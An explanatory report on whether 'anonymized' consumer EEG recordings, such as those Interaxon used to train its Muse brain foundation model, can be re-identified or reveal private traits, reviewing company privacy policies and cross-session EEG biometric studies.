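# Re-identification and inference of private traits from anonymized consumer EEG recordings

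## What do headband makers record, and what do they mean by "anonymized"?

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, forehead or ears. Doctors use it to diagnose epilepsy and to study sleep. Since the 2010s, companies have also sold EEG devices to the public, mostly headbands, headphones and earbuds that report on the wearer's sleep, meditation or concentration. Some of these companies now train AI models on their customers' recordings, and they usually assure people that the recordings carry no names. Whether a recording without a name is anonymous depends partly on the signal itself and partly on what else the company stores with it.

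### The Muse investigation

In November 2026 the magazine *Science* published a year-long investigation of companies that collect brain data, part of the Pulitzer Center's journalism project *The Global Harvesting of Brain Data*. One of the companies was Interaxon, a Canadian firm that makes the Muse headband for sleep and meditation. Interaxon had trained an AI model on about 50,000 hours of users' EEG recordings without explicitly telling them, according to Bradbury's (2026) account of the investigation for the security company Malwarebytes, *Muse sleep band users weren't told their brain data was training AI*.

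Interaxon removed names and email addresses before the training. After questions from *Science*, the company's chief marketing officer, Nadia Kumentas, acknowledged that it should inform users explicitly. Interaxon then rewrote its privacy policy, which now mentions that it trains machine-learning models on de-identified data. The change came after the training, and as Bradbury points out, removing the influence of particular recordings from a finished model is extremely difficult.

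Interaxon's model is a brain foundation model, a large AI model that developers train on many people's brain recordings and then adapt to particular tasks, such as identifying sleep stages. A common training method is to hide stretches of signal and adjust the model until it fills the gaps well. This method requires a great deal of EEG but no labels from doctors, so a headband maker's archive is valuable. Such a model might learn the patterns that go with seizures, though Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026) adds that the investigation did not establish that Interaxon's model can detect seizures.

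Interaxon advertised the model in a June 2025 press release as a "foundation brain model trained on the world's largest EEG dataset" (Muse, 2025). On the Muse product pages, the company put the training set at more than 80,000 sessions and its whole archive at a billion minutes, or nearly 17 million hours. If the 80,000 sessions and the 50,000 hours are the same training set, the average recording lasted under 40 minutes, which sounds more like meditation than a night's sleep. We can't work out the number of people from either figure, since one keen meditator can contribute hundreds of sessions. Interaxon did not plainly state in its privacy policy, where a customer wondering about the use of the recordings would look, that it used them to train the model.

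Interaxon was not alone in this. Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* reports that consumer companies have together accumulated tens of millions of hours of EEG, and that several are building brain foundation models that their privacy policies did not at first mention. *Science* also reviewed 57 companies that collect brain data. Only six explicitly ruled out selling it, and more than two-thirds allow it to pass to a new owner if another firm buys the company. Eleven had a privacy policy only for website visitors and four had none, so about a quarter gave device users no written privacy terms.

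These figures describe what companies reserve the right to do. A company that has not ruled out selling brain data may never have sold any. An earlier review, *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024), examined the privacy practices of consumer neurotechnology companies for the Neurorights Foundation, an advocacy group. Tech Times UK reports that 29 of the 30 companies reviewed appeared to have access to their customers' neural data.

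### What the companies tell their customers

Other makers give assurances similar to Interaxon's, some of them much stronger. The strongest comes from EMOTIV, which sells EEG headsets and earbuds. In its *Privacy Policy* (2025), the company says it does not class brainwave recordings as personal information because a recording "on its own, does not and cannot identify you". This is a factual claim that research can test.

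Elsewhere in the same document, EMOTIV defines "protected health information", a category in American health law, as individually identifiable health information, and then states that it collects such information when users submit EEG data. This is compatible with the earlier statement only if the words "on its own" distinguish a recording inside a customer's account, which is tied to a name, from a copy outside the account, which supposedly is not.

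Neurable, an American company whose EEG technology goes into headphones, by contrast classifies brainwave data as personal information. Its *Privacy Policy* (2024) lists brainwave data among the personal information it may collect, and the company collects the raw signal only from users who opt in. Neurable reserves the right to turn personal information into "de-identified and/or anonymized data" by removing whatever makes it identifiable, and to share the result with third parties. It promises not to re-identify anyone. In an article on its website, Neurable describes its training material as "consented, de-identified neurodata" and says that it does not sell brain data and that EEG cannot read a person's mind. The claim about mind reading is a different defense from anonymity because it concerns what a recording reveals, regardless of whose it is.

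NextSense, which makes EEG earbuds, tells customers that data sharing is off by default and that its safeguards include "anonymization" (Shure, 2025, *How we keep your data safe*). So companies in this small industry describe the same kind of recording as personal information, de-identified, anonymized, or incapable of identifying anybody. Knowing what a recording contains helps show which description fits.

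### What an electrode picks up

Brain cells communicate through small electrical currents. One cell's current is too weak to detect through the skull, but when many thousands of neighboring cells near the brain's surface are active in step, their currents add up to a voltage of some tens of millionths of a volt at the scalp. An electrode measures this voltage against a second, reference electrode, hundreds of times a second. The signal from one electrode position is called a channel. Because the skull blurs the currents and each electrode picks up a wide area, a channel mixes the activity of many groups of cells. It also contains voltages from outside the brain, mainly from eye movements, blinks and the muscles of the face and jaw.

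Analysts usually break the line down into slow and fast waves and calculate how much of the signal's strength lies at each frequency, which gives the power spectrum. By convention they sum the spectrum into bands: delta (about 1 to 4 cycles a second), theta (4 to 8), alpha (8 to 13), beta (13 to 30) and gamma (above 30). The edges of the bands differ a little from author to author.

Some links between EEG frequency bands and brain states are well established. Delta waves dominate deep sleep, and in most people alpha waves grow stronger when they close their eyes. Consumer material describes such links less precisely. Interaxon's Muse pages link beta waves to focus and problem-solving, while *Muse 2 Headband Specifications (Neuronal Tracking)* (IFE Experiential Classroom, 2022), a teaching sheet on the same headband, links them to anxiety as well as attention.

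The most established everyday use of EEG is in tracking sleep. Specialists classify each 30-second piece of a night as wakefulness, as rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, in which most vivid dreams occur, or as one of three stages of non-REM sleep. In the lightest stage, the alpha waves of relaxed wakefulness fade. Short bursts of faster waves, called sleep spindles, appear in the middle stage, and large, slow delta waves appear in the deepest. Sleep laboratories also place electrodes beside the eyes and on the chin, because REM sleep is hard to tell from light sleep or wakefulness by brainwaves alone. Headbands use algorithms to identify the same stages from fewer signals.

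### How a headband differs from a clinical cap

A clinical cap typically has about 20 or more electrodes across the whole head, and a technician applies conductive gel or paste under each one. A Muse has four active electrodes, according to RRID's *Muse*, an entry in a catalog of research equipment. Two sit on the forehead and two behind the ears. They are dry, so they need no gel or paste. In the latest model, the Muse S Athena, they are made of Muse's silver-thread fabric, which the wearer puts against the skin. Some devices have more sensors. *Brain-sensing headphones know when your focus starts to drift* (White, 2026) describes a pair of Neurable headphones with 12.

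Dry electrodes made the consumer market possible. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, counted 153 consumer companies among 271 neurotechnology firms, and nearly 64 percent of the consumer companies rely on EEG. According to CFG's *Neurotech consumer market atlas*, makers gained convenience by giving up gel and using fewer channels, but lost signal fidelity. A forehead band also has no electrode at the back of the head, where alpha waves are usually strongest, and its sensors sit right above the eyes, where blinks overwhelm the signal.

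Headbands record fewer channels than clinical EEG, but they can record the same person for much longer. A routine hospital EEG lasts well under an hour, and most patients have only a few. A customer who sleeps in a headband can produce thousands of hours of recordings over a year, in the same bed and at roughly the same times. Fewer channels make a person harder to recognize, while more hours make it easier, and which effect is larger has to be measured. Tech Times UK is therefore right to caution that findings from clinical EEG do not establish what someone could learn from a Muse.

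### What travels with the recording

An independent phone app, Mind Monitor, can export the data from a Muse 2 headband, which includes more than brainwaves. IFE Experiential Classroom lists the fields. Each row gives the date and the time to the millisecond, the raw voltage at each of the four electrodes, sampled 256 times a second, and the strength of each of the five brainwave bands at each electrode. The app also records head tilt and rotation, whether the headband is being worn, the contact quality at each sensor, the battery level, and markers for blinks and jaw clenches. The raw voltages alone come to more than 29 million numbers in eight hours.

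Interaxon added an optical pulse sensor to newer Muse headbands in 2018 and sleep tracking in 2019, according to Muse's *Our story*, the company's own timeline. The 2025 Athena model also shines near-infrared light into the forehead to estimate blood oxygen in the front of the brain. Heart rate is part of what UNESCO calls indirect neural data. *Mind Your Mind* (2026), a guide from the European brain-research organization EBRAINS, explains that term as information from which someone can infer a mental state.

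Makers may also collect data tied to a customer's account. Interaxon declares in the App Store's *Muse* entry that the app may collect location, contact details, purchases and identifiers and link them to the user's identity. Neurable may log a user number, a device number and an IP address, and it invites users to disclose conditions such as ADHD. Neurosity's *Privacy policy* lists session start and end times among the data collected, along with notes that users type when they tag an emotion.

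EMOTIV collects age, gender, country of birth and of residence, handedness, education, number of languages and musical ability, and it classes none of these as personal information. Although each detail fits millions of people, the combination may fit very few, particularly in a small country. Interaxon removed only names and email addresses before training, which are a small part of what a company can hold about one night's sleep.

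### One record, three words

Suppose a 43-year-old customer named Maria Lund wears a four-electrode headband on the night of March 3. The company's record contains her name, email address, account number, age and sex, the headband's serial number, the exact time she fell asleep, and her pulse, movements and EEG.

A record is de-identified once the company removes direct identifiers such as Maria's name and email address, even if someone could still work out that the record is hers. For instance, if the serial number stays in the file, anyone with the sales records can look up who bought that headband. Going by the news coverage, Interaxon de-identified its records in this sense.

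The record becomes pseudonymized when the company labels it with a code, say 58213, and somebody holds the key that links the code to Maria. Companies like this arrangement because it keeps all her nights together under one label. EMOTIV, for example, attaches an "OwnerID", which it calls anonymous, to each customer's EEG, and only the user account links that number to the customer's name. If the customer deletes the account, EMOTIV destroys the link but may keep the pseudonymized recordings for research and to improve its services. Destroying the link protects Maria because nobody can use the code to look her up any more, but it doesn't change the recordings themselves.

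"Anonymized" is the strictest of these terms. It means the data has been altered so that nobody can identify Maria by any means they are reasonably likely to use. Deleting a set list of fields doesn't by itself meet this standard, because the standard is about the outcome. Some legal tests of anonymity are looser. An average over ten thousand sleepers would normally meet the standard, but a full night of Maria's EEG meets it only if the waves themselves can't be used to identify her.

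| In Maria's record | De-identified | Pseudonymized | Anonymized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, email address | deleted | kept apart, with the key | deleted |
| Account number | may remain | replaced by a code | deleted |
| Device number, exact times | may remain | may remain | deleted or made coarse |
| Age, sex | may remain | may remain | deleted or made coarse |
| EEG, pulse, movement | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged only if nobody can match them to Maria |

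The companies' assurances are weakest in the bottom row. Neurable uses "de-identified and/or anonymized" for data that has been through a single procedure, the removal of identifying information. That procedure works only if the identifying information can be removed without making the recording useless. Neurable also promises not to re-identify anyone, but that promise doesn't bind a thief who copies the files.

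### Three separate questions

Singling out means telling one person's recordings apart from everyone else's, without necessarily knowing who the person is. An analyst who can single Maria out could pick out her nights from a set of unlabeled recordings and still not know who she is.

Re-identification means attaching a real identity to a recording that had none. Even if Maria's brainwaves are distinctive, the analyst needs something with her name on it to compare with the recording, such as a hospital EEG, a sales record for the headband, or a diary of when she slept.

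Trait inference means predicting a fact about a person, such as their age or a disease, from the recording. It works the same way whether or not the analyst knows whose recording it is, and it can harm a user even if nobody identifies her. For example, a company that infers a sleep disorder from the recordings under code 58213 can change what its app offers or charges that user.

People often treat evidence on one of these questions as evidence on another. Tech Times UK, in a passage on what brainwaves could reveal, cites both a 2018 Korea University study, in which a system identified people from their resting EEG with a mean accuracy of 88.4 percent, and Ben-Gurion University work on personality and cognitive ability. The Korean result concerns how distinctive EEG was among 17 participants, where guessing would succeed about 6 percent of the time, while the Israeli work concerns traits.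 Neither involved finding the name of an unknown person among the more than 500,000 members that Muse advertises.

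## How well can a person be recognized by brainwaves?

A computer can often pick the owner of an unlabeled EEG recording out of a few dozen people if it already has a named recording from each of them. When the two recordings are from different days, accuracy in laboratory experiments ranges from under 50 percent to over 90 percent. In the largest such test, with 920 hospital patients, a program chose the right person 36 percent of the time from 15 seconds of signal and 47 percent of the time from a minute. Most results close to 100 percent come from an easier test, in which both recordings were made in the same sitting.

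### Why EEG differs between people

Hans Berger first recorded human EEG in 1924, and by the 1960s researchers were studying how it differs between people, according to *The Time-Robustness Analysis of Individual Identification Based on Resting-State EEG*. Anatomy explains part of the difference. Everyone's brain surface folds differently, so a group of cells that faces an electrode directly in one person may lie on the side of a fold in another and produce a different voltage pattern on the scalp. Skull thickness also varies, which affects how much the signal is blurred.

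*Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey of deep-learning methods, also lists baseline rhythms and the mental strategies used in a task among the differences between people. These differences are a large obstacle for engineers who want one program to read everyone's brainwaves. In an experiment by Özdenizci and colleagues that the survey cites, a standard neural network told 40 people apart with up to 62.6 percent accuracy, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing.

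The most conspicuous personal feature is the alpha peak, a hump in the power spectrum at around 10 cycles a second. One adult's peak may be at 9 and another's at 11, and peaks also differ in height. These differences are fairly stable. *A resource for assessing information processing in the developing brain* cites work in which repeated measurements of alpha and beta power had a reliability of 0.8 to above 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement. A few electrodes are enough to capture the peak. Näpflin and colleagues used three channels to recognize people from the spectrum and the height and frequency of its peak, with 88 percent accuracy in a group of 20 after 450 days. *Challenges and Future Perspectives on Electroencephalogram-Based Biometrics in Person Recognition* (Chan, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) includes this result in its review of long-term studies.

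The power spectrum slopes downward beneath its peaks because slow waves are stronger than fast ones. The slope roughly follows the rule P(f) = A / f^k, where P(f) is the power at frequency f, A is the overall strength, and k sets the steepness. If k is 1, power halves each time the frequency doubles. If k is 1.5, it drops to about 35 percent. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (Ugail, Wirt and Howard, 2026) cites Demuru and Fraschini's finding that this sloping part alone distinguishes people well.

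People also differ in how closely the signals at two electrodes rise and fall together. *On the Specificity and Permanence of Electroencephalography Functional Connectivity* presents these patterns as distinctive to each person and lasting, at least in people at rest. Their source is unclear. Wu, Ramdas and Wehbe (2022), in *Brainprints*, found that correlations between sensors on opposite sides of the head helped to identify people. This suggests that brain areas work together differently in each person, but Wu and colleagues could not rule out skull shape as the cause.

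Genes account for much of this variety. Twin studies compare identical twins, who share practically all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half. The EEGs of identical twins are much more alike, particularly in the strength and peak frequency of alpha waves, so researchers infer that genes explain more than half of the variation in these features. The study in *Person-identifying brainprints are stably embedded in EEG mindprints* recruited twin pairs but put only one twin from each pair into a test, so its program never had to tell twins apart.

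Signals from outside the brain, such as blinks and jaw tension, can also be distinctive. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Spectral Features for Cross-Session EEG Biometric Identification and Verification*, removed 143 eye-related and 77 muscle-related components from 28 recordings before they tried to identify their 14 participants. Their program still recognized people on another day several times more often than chance, so recognition did not depend entirely on eye and muscle signals. The distinction matters little for privacy. If Maria Lund, the headband customer from the earlier example, always clenches her jaw in the same way, that habit can identify her just as a brain rhythm can.

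### How an identification system works

Suppose a laboratory has reference recordings labeled with the names of Maria and 29 other people, and wants to know which of them produced an unlabeled recording from a later visit. *Evidence of Task-Independent Person-Specific Signatures in EEG using Subspace Techniques* (Kumar, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) describes a system built to do this by adapting methods that recognize speakers by their voices.

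The program first cuts the signal into 15-second segments, then divides each segment into windows of about a third of a second. It calculates the power spectrum from 3 to 30 cycles a second for every window and every channel. With nine channels, one segment yields more than 350 spectra.

It then condenses these spectra into an embedding, a much shorter list of numbers. Kumar and colleagues trained this step to produce similar lists for segments from the same person, whatever the person had been doing, and different lists for segments from different people. Speech software is trained the same way to recognize a voice regardless of the words. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reports that general-purpose EEG models encode who the person is far more strongly than chance, although nobody trained them to.

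To compare the unlabeled segment with Maria's reference recordings, the program treats the two embeddings as arrows and measures the angle between them. If w is Maria's embedding and t is the unlabeled one, the score is

(w · t) / (|w| |t|),

which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The program calculates this score for all 30 people and chooses the highest. Wu and colleagues used an even simpler rule, with no training at all. They computed one summary per person, such as the average power spectrum, and assigned the unlabeled summary to the person whose reference summary correlated with it most.

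Recognition is more reliable with a longer recording because passing fluctuations average out. Kumar and colleagues raised accuracy on their 30 volunteers from 86.4 to 93.4 percent by using 60 seconds of signal instead of 15. A program can also identify the person from each segment separately and combine the results by vote.

### What the scores mean

In this example Maria is certain to be on the list, so the program never has to decide whether she is missing from it. This is called closed-set identification, and its accuracy is the share of attempts in which the program's first choice is right. The chance level is one divided by the number of people on the list, so 50 percent accuracy is no better than guessing with two people but 500 times better with a thousand. Because the researchers supply the names, a correct choice shows only that the program can single Maria out. *An expert consensus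 on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026) treats singling out as a precondition for re-identification.

Many researchers study EEG as a replacement for passwords, which involves a different task, verification. A user claims to be Maria, and the program compares the user's EEG with Maria's reference recordings only. It accepts the claim if the similarity score exceeds a threshold. With a higher threshold, the program accepts strangers less often but rejects Maria more often. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where these two mistakes are equally frequent. A lower rate is better, and guessing gives 50 percent.

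Ordinary accuracy can be misleading in verification. Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026), in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, reran an older method that decides whether a recording belongs to one particular person or to any of 53 others. It was right 99.78 percent of the time, but a program that always answered "someone else" would be right 98.1 percent of the time, and the method rejected about a tenth of the person's own recordings.

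A good equal error rate doesn't guarantee good identification either. In tests on synthetic data and on faces, *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) found that the equal error rate stays about the same as the list of candidates grows, while the share of correct first choices falls. Kumar and colleagues' system had an equal error rate of 14.2 percent on the 920 patients. At the threshold that gives this rate, a program comparing one segment with the 919 wrong patients would accept about 130 of them.

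*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites measurements by Vareto and colleagues in which face recognition accuracy drops by a roughly constant amount each time the list of people grows tenfold. Nobody has tested EEG on lists as long as those used for faces, so accuracy measured on 30 or 50 people is, by itself, weak evidence of how well a person could be recognized among a company's hundreds of thousands of customers.

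### Recognition within one session

The Korean experiment mentioned in the news reports on the Muse headband is *Individual identification based on resting-state EEG* by Choi, Choi and Hwang (2018). Its 17 participants repeatedly opened and closed their eyes, which changed their alpha waves. The pattern of this change across electrodes and frequencies differed from person to person. The researchers correlated these patterns to reach the 88.4 percent accuracy, and concluded that authentication by resting EEG was feasible.

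Other experiments have achieved higher accuracy. In *CNN-Based Personal Identification System Using Resting State Electroencephalography*, Fan, Shi and Li (2021) reached 99.32 percent accuracy on a public database of 109 people, with an equal error rate of 0.18 percent, using only 14 channels and half a second of signal. In *Decoding real-world visual scenes from alpha and gamma band flicker evoked oscillations*, a single electrode was typically enough to tell 20 people apart by their brains' response to flicker, with a median accuracy of 97.8 percent within one session.

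Wu and colleagues identified people using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of the same brain currents whose voltages EEG measures. Eight people read a chapter of *Harry Potter* in the scanner, one word every half second. A program identified the reader 94 percent of the time from all the sensors' readings at a single instant, compared with 12.5 percent by chance. Given summaries of 300 words' worth of signal, it made no mistakes.

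Wu and colleagues called this result "surprisingly easy" and were suspicious of it. Each time someone puts on an EEG cap, the electrodes land in slightly different places, some make better contact than others, and nearby equipment adds electrical noise. These conditions last for the whole session and change by the next one. If a database holds only one session per person, they identify the person as reliably as brain activity does. A program may then learn to recognize Maria's recording by its loose electrode without learning anything about Maria herself.

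Chen and colleagues compared accuracy when training and test data came from the same day and from different days. They recorded 14 people on two days with 64 channels while the participants gripped an object or imagined doing so. When training and test data both came from the first day, the best set of features gave 99.5 percent accuracy. When the test data came from the second day, the best of five programs reached 47.4 percent and the worst 19.9 percent, compared with 7.1 percent by chance.

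They then added 5 percent of the second day's data, with labels, to the training material. Accuracy on the rest of that day's data rose to between 94.6 and 99.9 percent for the four simpler programs. The extra data may have taught the programs how each person's brain activity had shifted since the first day, or only how each person's electrodes sat on the second; the experiment can't distinguish the two. Someone trying to identify an unnamed recording has no labeled sample from the same day, so the relevant figure for them is 47 percent.

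### Recognition on another day

In cross-session tests, the reference and the unlabeled recording come from different occasions, so a match cannot rely on noise specific to one day. The table gives the best result from each of the main tests for the stated amount of signal, using no labeled data from the test day.

| Experiment | People | Channels | Time between sessions | Signal per decision | Correct | Chance |
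|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients (Kumar and colleagues) | 920 | 9 | 10 months on average | 15 seconds | 35.9% | 0.1% |
| Imagined movement (Muhaimin and Nagarajan) | 54 | 20 | different days | 4 seconds | 90.8% | 1.9% |
| Twelve different tasks (Kumar and colleagues) | 30 | 9 | 44 days on average | 15 seconds | 86.4% | 3.3% |
| Rest, eyes closed (Näpflin and colleagues) | 20 | 3 | 450 days | about 5 minutes | 88% | 5% |
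| MEG matched to EEG (Wu and colleagues) | 15 | averaged over all sensors | different days | 200 seconds | 43% | 6.7% |
| Gripping, real or imagined (Chen and colleagues) | 14 | 64 | different days | 4 seconds | 47.4% | 7.1% |

Every result is far above chance, so electrode placement and the day's noise can't be the whole explanation. Something about the person persists.

How much identifying information a program can extract from EEG depends heavily on the method. Muhaimin and Nagarajan identified people much more accurately in a group of 54 than Chen and colleagues did in a group of 14, although both used about four seconds of signal and a similar task. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues mainly described each channel separately, while Muhaimin and Nagarajan's most accurate program used how the channels vary together. When Muhaimin and Nagarajan limited a program to the power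 in each channel, accuracy on the same 54 people fell from 90.8 to 69.0 percent. Chen and colleagues also removed eye and muscle activity, which may have removed some identifying information.

Recognition usually gets worse over time. According to a review by Chan and colleagues, Hu and colleagues' single-channel system, tested on 11 people, correctly accepted 94.6 percent of recordings after a day, 83.6 percent after a week and 78.2 percent after six months. Cheng's system, which used 12 channels and was tested on 14 people, dropped from 87.7 percent to 42.9 percent in a year. But Ruiz-Blondet and colleagues recognized all 20 of their participants after 282 days by combining the brain's responses to several kinds of stimuli.

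The longest EEG series in Kumar and colleagues' overview followed 45 people through five sessions over up to three years. With 19 channels and five seconds of signal, the equal error rate was 6.6 percent at rest with eyes closed and 10.6 percent with eyes open. MEG has produced a similar result over a longer period. *Identifying individuals from their brain natural frequency fingerprints* used maps of the dominant rhythm in each part of the brain to correctly match 20 of 27 people between sessions up to 1,696 days (about 4.6 years) apart.

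Ugail and colleagues measured permanence more directly. They took recordings of 15 people on days 1, 7, 80 and 200 and split the variation in each feature of the power spectrum into a part due to the person, a part due to the session, and a remainder. The intraclass correlation is then

person / (person + session + remainder),

which approaches 1 if a feature depends only on whose head it comes from. Averaged over 630 features, the person accounted for substantially more of the variation than the session did. Their complete database has 395 people, but 380 of them came only once, so the evidence on permanence rests on the other 15.

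### The Notre Dame experiments

In October 2026, Muhaimin and Nagarajan of the University of Notre Dame published a method for hiding identity in EEG. To establish a baseline, they first tried to match people across sessions in unprotected recordings. They used two public brain-computer interface datasets in which volunteers imagined moving parts of their body. One has nine people and 22 channels, with 288 trials per person in each session. The other has 54 people, and the researchers used 20 of its channels. Each person attended two sessions.

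The simulated attacker receives the first session labeled by person, trains a program on it, and then assigns trials from the second session to people. Most of the programs work on the covariance of a trial, a table of how strongly each channel varies and how closely each pair of channels varies together. The researchers first filtered the signal to between 8 and 30 cycles a second, which made the attack stronger. Without the filter, the best of the five covariance programs reached 85.1 percent on the smaller dataset and 89.2 percent on the larger.

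| What the program used | 9 people (chance 11.1%) | 54 people (chance 1.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| **One trial** | | |
| Covariance, standard classifier | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Covariance plus average response | 87.6% | 88.6% |
| Covariance, deep network | 89.9% | 66.1% |
| Spatial filters, first classifier | 73.2% | 83.5% |
| Spatial filters, second classifier | 77.3% | 85.9% |
| Power in each channel separately | 84.3% | 69.0% |
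| Signal over time, deep network | 94.4% | 79.1% |
| **All of a person's trials in the session** | | |
| Nearest average covariance | 100% | 90.7% |
| Highest average score | 88.9% | 92.6% |
| Most confident single trial | 88.9% | 90.7% |
| Majority vote | 88.9% | 94.4% |

The headline figure of 90.8 percent is the best result among the five covariance programs, and by coincidence it is the same for both datasets. A deep network that processes the signal over time did better on the nine people, at 94.4 percent. The study's results are therefore a minimum for what an attacker with a better program could achieve.

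Anyone who has a recorded session has all of its trials and can pool them to identify the person. The nearest-average method converts each trial's covariance to a point, averages a person's points, and picks the closest average from the first session. With this method, pooling raised accuracy on the nine people from 88.3 percent with one trial to 100 percent with fifty. On the 54 people, accuracy rose from 82.5 percent to 90.7 percent (49 people) with all trials.

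Linkage was thus higher in the smaller dataset by this method, but a majority vote reversed the order, identifying eight of the nine people and 51 of the 54. The comparison is weak evidence because, with only nine people, one person changes the result by 11 percentage points. The one miss among the nine is still informative, because it remained even when the vote used all 288 trials. Pooling trials cancels random errors, but if a program systematically mistakes one person for another, more trials only make that mistake more consistent.

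Muhaimin and Nagarajan also tested how the number of candidates affects accuracy. Using people from the larger dataset, their covariance-based deep network's accuracy fell from 87.0 percent with 9 people to 82.4 percent with 18, 74.0 percent with 27 and 66.1 percent with all 54. The recordings were of the same quality throughout, so the drop came from the added candidates. How steeply accuracy falls seems to depend on the program, since the best one still reached 90.8 percent with 54 people.

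### The largest test

Kumar and colleagues studied far more than 54 people by using the archive of Temple University's hospital, which holds more than 20,000 clinical recordings. They kept patients with at least two usable sessions and discarded recordings labeled as showing abnormal activity, such as seizures. This left 920 patients and 2,889 sessions. They trained the program on each patient's earlier sessions and tested whether it could recognize the patient in later ones. The gap between training and the last test session averaged 10 months and ranged from less than a day to more than ten years.

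The 35.9 percent accuracy from 15 seconds of EEG is about 330 times chance. Accuracy rose to 42.9 percent with 30 seconds and 47.0 percent with 60. The data came from ordinary hospital recordings. Some patients slept, others breathed hard or looked at flashing lights on a doctor's instructions, and nobody noted what each patient was doing. Kumar and colleagues found that many sessions were still noisy or abnormal. Their study included more people than any earlier study of EEG recognition.

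Accuracy on these same recordings varied widely with the program. Two speaker-recognition methods scored 5.4 and 9.0 percent when used unchanged, and 27.2 and 30.0 percent after the researchers adapted them to keep the channels separate. Combining the two gave the final result. A low score can therefore result from a poor program, and a program written today could probably beat the 2020 figure on the same archive.

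The program also worked on people it had not been trained on. For a random fifth of the patients, accuracy was 45.6 percent when their recordings were used in training and 38.7 percent when they were used only as reference recordings. Someone could therefore train a program on a public archive and use it to compare recordings of other people.

### What a second session leaves unchanged

Most volunteers in cross-session tests return to the same laboratory, wear the same model of cap and repeat the same task. A cap that is tight on a large head may spread its electrodes the same way at every visit. Ugail and colleagues caution that the personal signature they measured may include such recording effects as well as brain activity. Such effects would help link two nights of recordings from one customer's headband, but they wouldn't help match those recordings to a hospital EEG.

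Chan and colleagues suggested that EEG has an advantage over fingerprints as a password because a system can ask users for a different mental task to get different features. Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that changing the task may not prevent recognition. They trained a program on all tasks but one, then tested it on the remaining task, repeating this for each task in groups of 4 to 17 people. Accuracy ranged from 64 to 98 percent. In *Person-identifying brainprints are stably embedded in EEG mindprints*, programs trained on set tasks also recognized people in recordings from a later week, when participants read, played games or did whatever else they liked in their seats. Accuracy was far above the 10 percent chance level.

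Recognizing people is harder when their brain state changes between recordings. Kumar and colleagues trained a program only on open-eye recordings of ten people, and it recognized them with closed eyes 37 percent of the time. When they trained it on both conditions, accuracy was 88 percent, even though the program still had to match closed-eye recordings to open-eye references. Wu and colleagues used the correlations between sensors to match 77 people between rest and a memory task with 77 percent accuracy. The power spectrum and the timing of the signal gave much lower accuracy. Both recordings of each person came from the same day, so that day's conditions could have made matching easier.

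The best way to address the same-session objection is to compare recordings from different machines as well as different days. Wu and colleagues used MEG and EEG recordings of 15 people who looked at the same pictures on different days. MEG scanners don't use scalp electrodes, so poor electrode contact or a displaced cap can't leave the same trace in both recordings. The program matched 43 percent of people correctly using either the power spectrum or the timing of the signal, compared with 6.7 percent expected by chance. The number of days between visits made no difference. Part of that success may come from the pictures, because both machines recorded how each person's brain responded to them, and two recordings from ordinary life would rarely share such a cue.

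## Does recognition work with a headband worn at home?

Recognition works with consumer EEG hardware, but with more errors than in the laboratory, and the groups tested so far are small. Sleep recordings are well suited to recognition because a person's sleep EEG changes little from night to night, and a sleep headband records hours of it at a time. The extra hours help less than one might expect because errors in recordings from the same night tend to go in the same direction.

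### Tests with consumer headsets

The Emotiv Epoc X is a headset with 14 electrodes that touch the scalp through felt pads soaked in salt water. In *NeuroShield*, Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe (2026) used a public set of recordings from 30 people who each wore the headset in four sessions. The first two sessions were an hour or two apart on the same day, and the others followed after two or three days.

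NeuroShield is a model that turns EEG from any number of electrodes into an embedding. The researchers trained it on 15,762 people's recordings from medical and research equipment, then fine-tuned it on recordings from some of the Emotiv wearers and tested it on recordings from others. Its equal error rate was 14.75 percent with one second of signal and 9.57 percent with four seconds, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

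On laboratory recordings with 89 channels, the fine-tuned model's error from one second of EEG was 7.7 percent, about half its error on the Emotiv recordings, even though some of the laboratory sessions were years apart. The Emotiv result may also be somewhat optimistic, because all four sessions took place within days of each other and the test used only part of a group of 30.

The choice of program matters as much on consumer hardware as in the laboratory. LaBraM, a general-purpose brain foundation model, had an error of 47 percent on the Emotiv recordings before fine-tuning and 31 percent afterwards. *Investigation of EEG-Based Biometric Identification Using State-of-the-Art Neural Architectures* (Benomar, Cao and colleagues, 2022) tested three neural networks on 21 people. According to *Effect of Emotional States on EEG-Based Biometric Identification*, they wore an older Emotiv model,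 the EPOC+. The networks identified the right person 63, 70 and 87 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for guessing.

Earbuds also pick up a usable signal. Avola, Crocetti and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Ear-EEG Signals for a Novel Biometric Authentication System*, identified people from in-ear recordings with an average accuracy of 82 percent. They had only one suitable dataset, so it is hard to know whether other earpieces would work as well.

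Some systems with very few electrodes have scored much higher, but those scores should be read cautiously. *Effect of Emotional States* cites one that used four electrodes at the front of the head and reached 99 percent accuracy with 12 people. *In-ear EEG biometrics for feasible and readily collectable real-world person authentication* (2017) sorts earlier experiments by whether the training and test recordings came from different days, and labels as biased a two-electrode system that had an equal error rate of 3.4 percent among 51 people.

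### How much four electrodes lose

The most informative evidence for the Muse is a simulation. In *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics*, Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe (2025) started from laboratory recordings of 345 people who memorized words in 6,007 sessions, an average of 17 each. To simulate each consumer headset, they kept only the electrodes at the positions it covers. They trained a new program for each layout on 230 people and tested it on 100 others. The table shows the equal error rates.

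| Electrodes kept | 1 second, any later session | 4 seconds, any later session | 4 seconds, next session, two reference sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 93 | 10.3% | 6.2% | 1.5% |
| 14 (Emotiv Epoc X) | 13.4% | 8.7% | 3.0% |
| 7 (DSI-VR300) | 16.6% | 11.6% | 5.4% |
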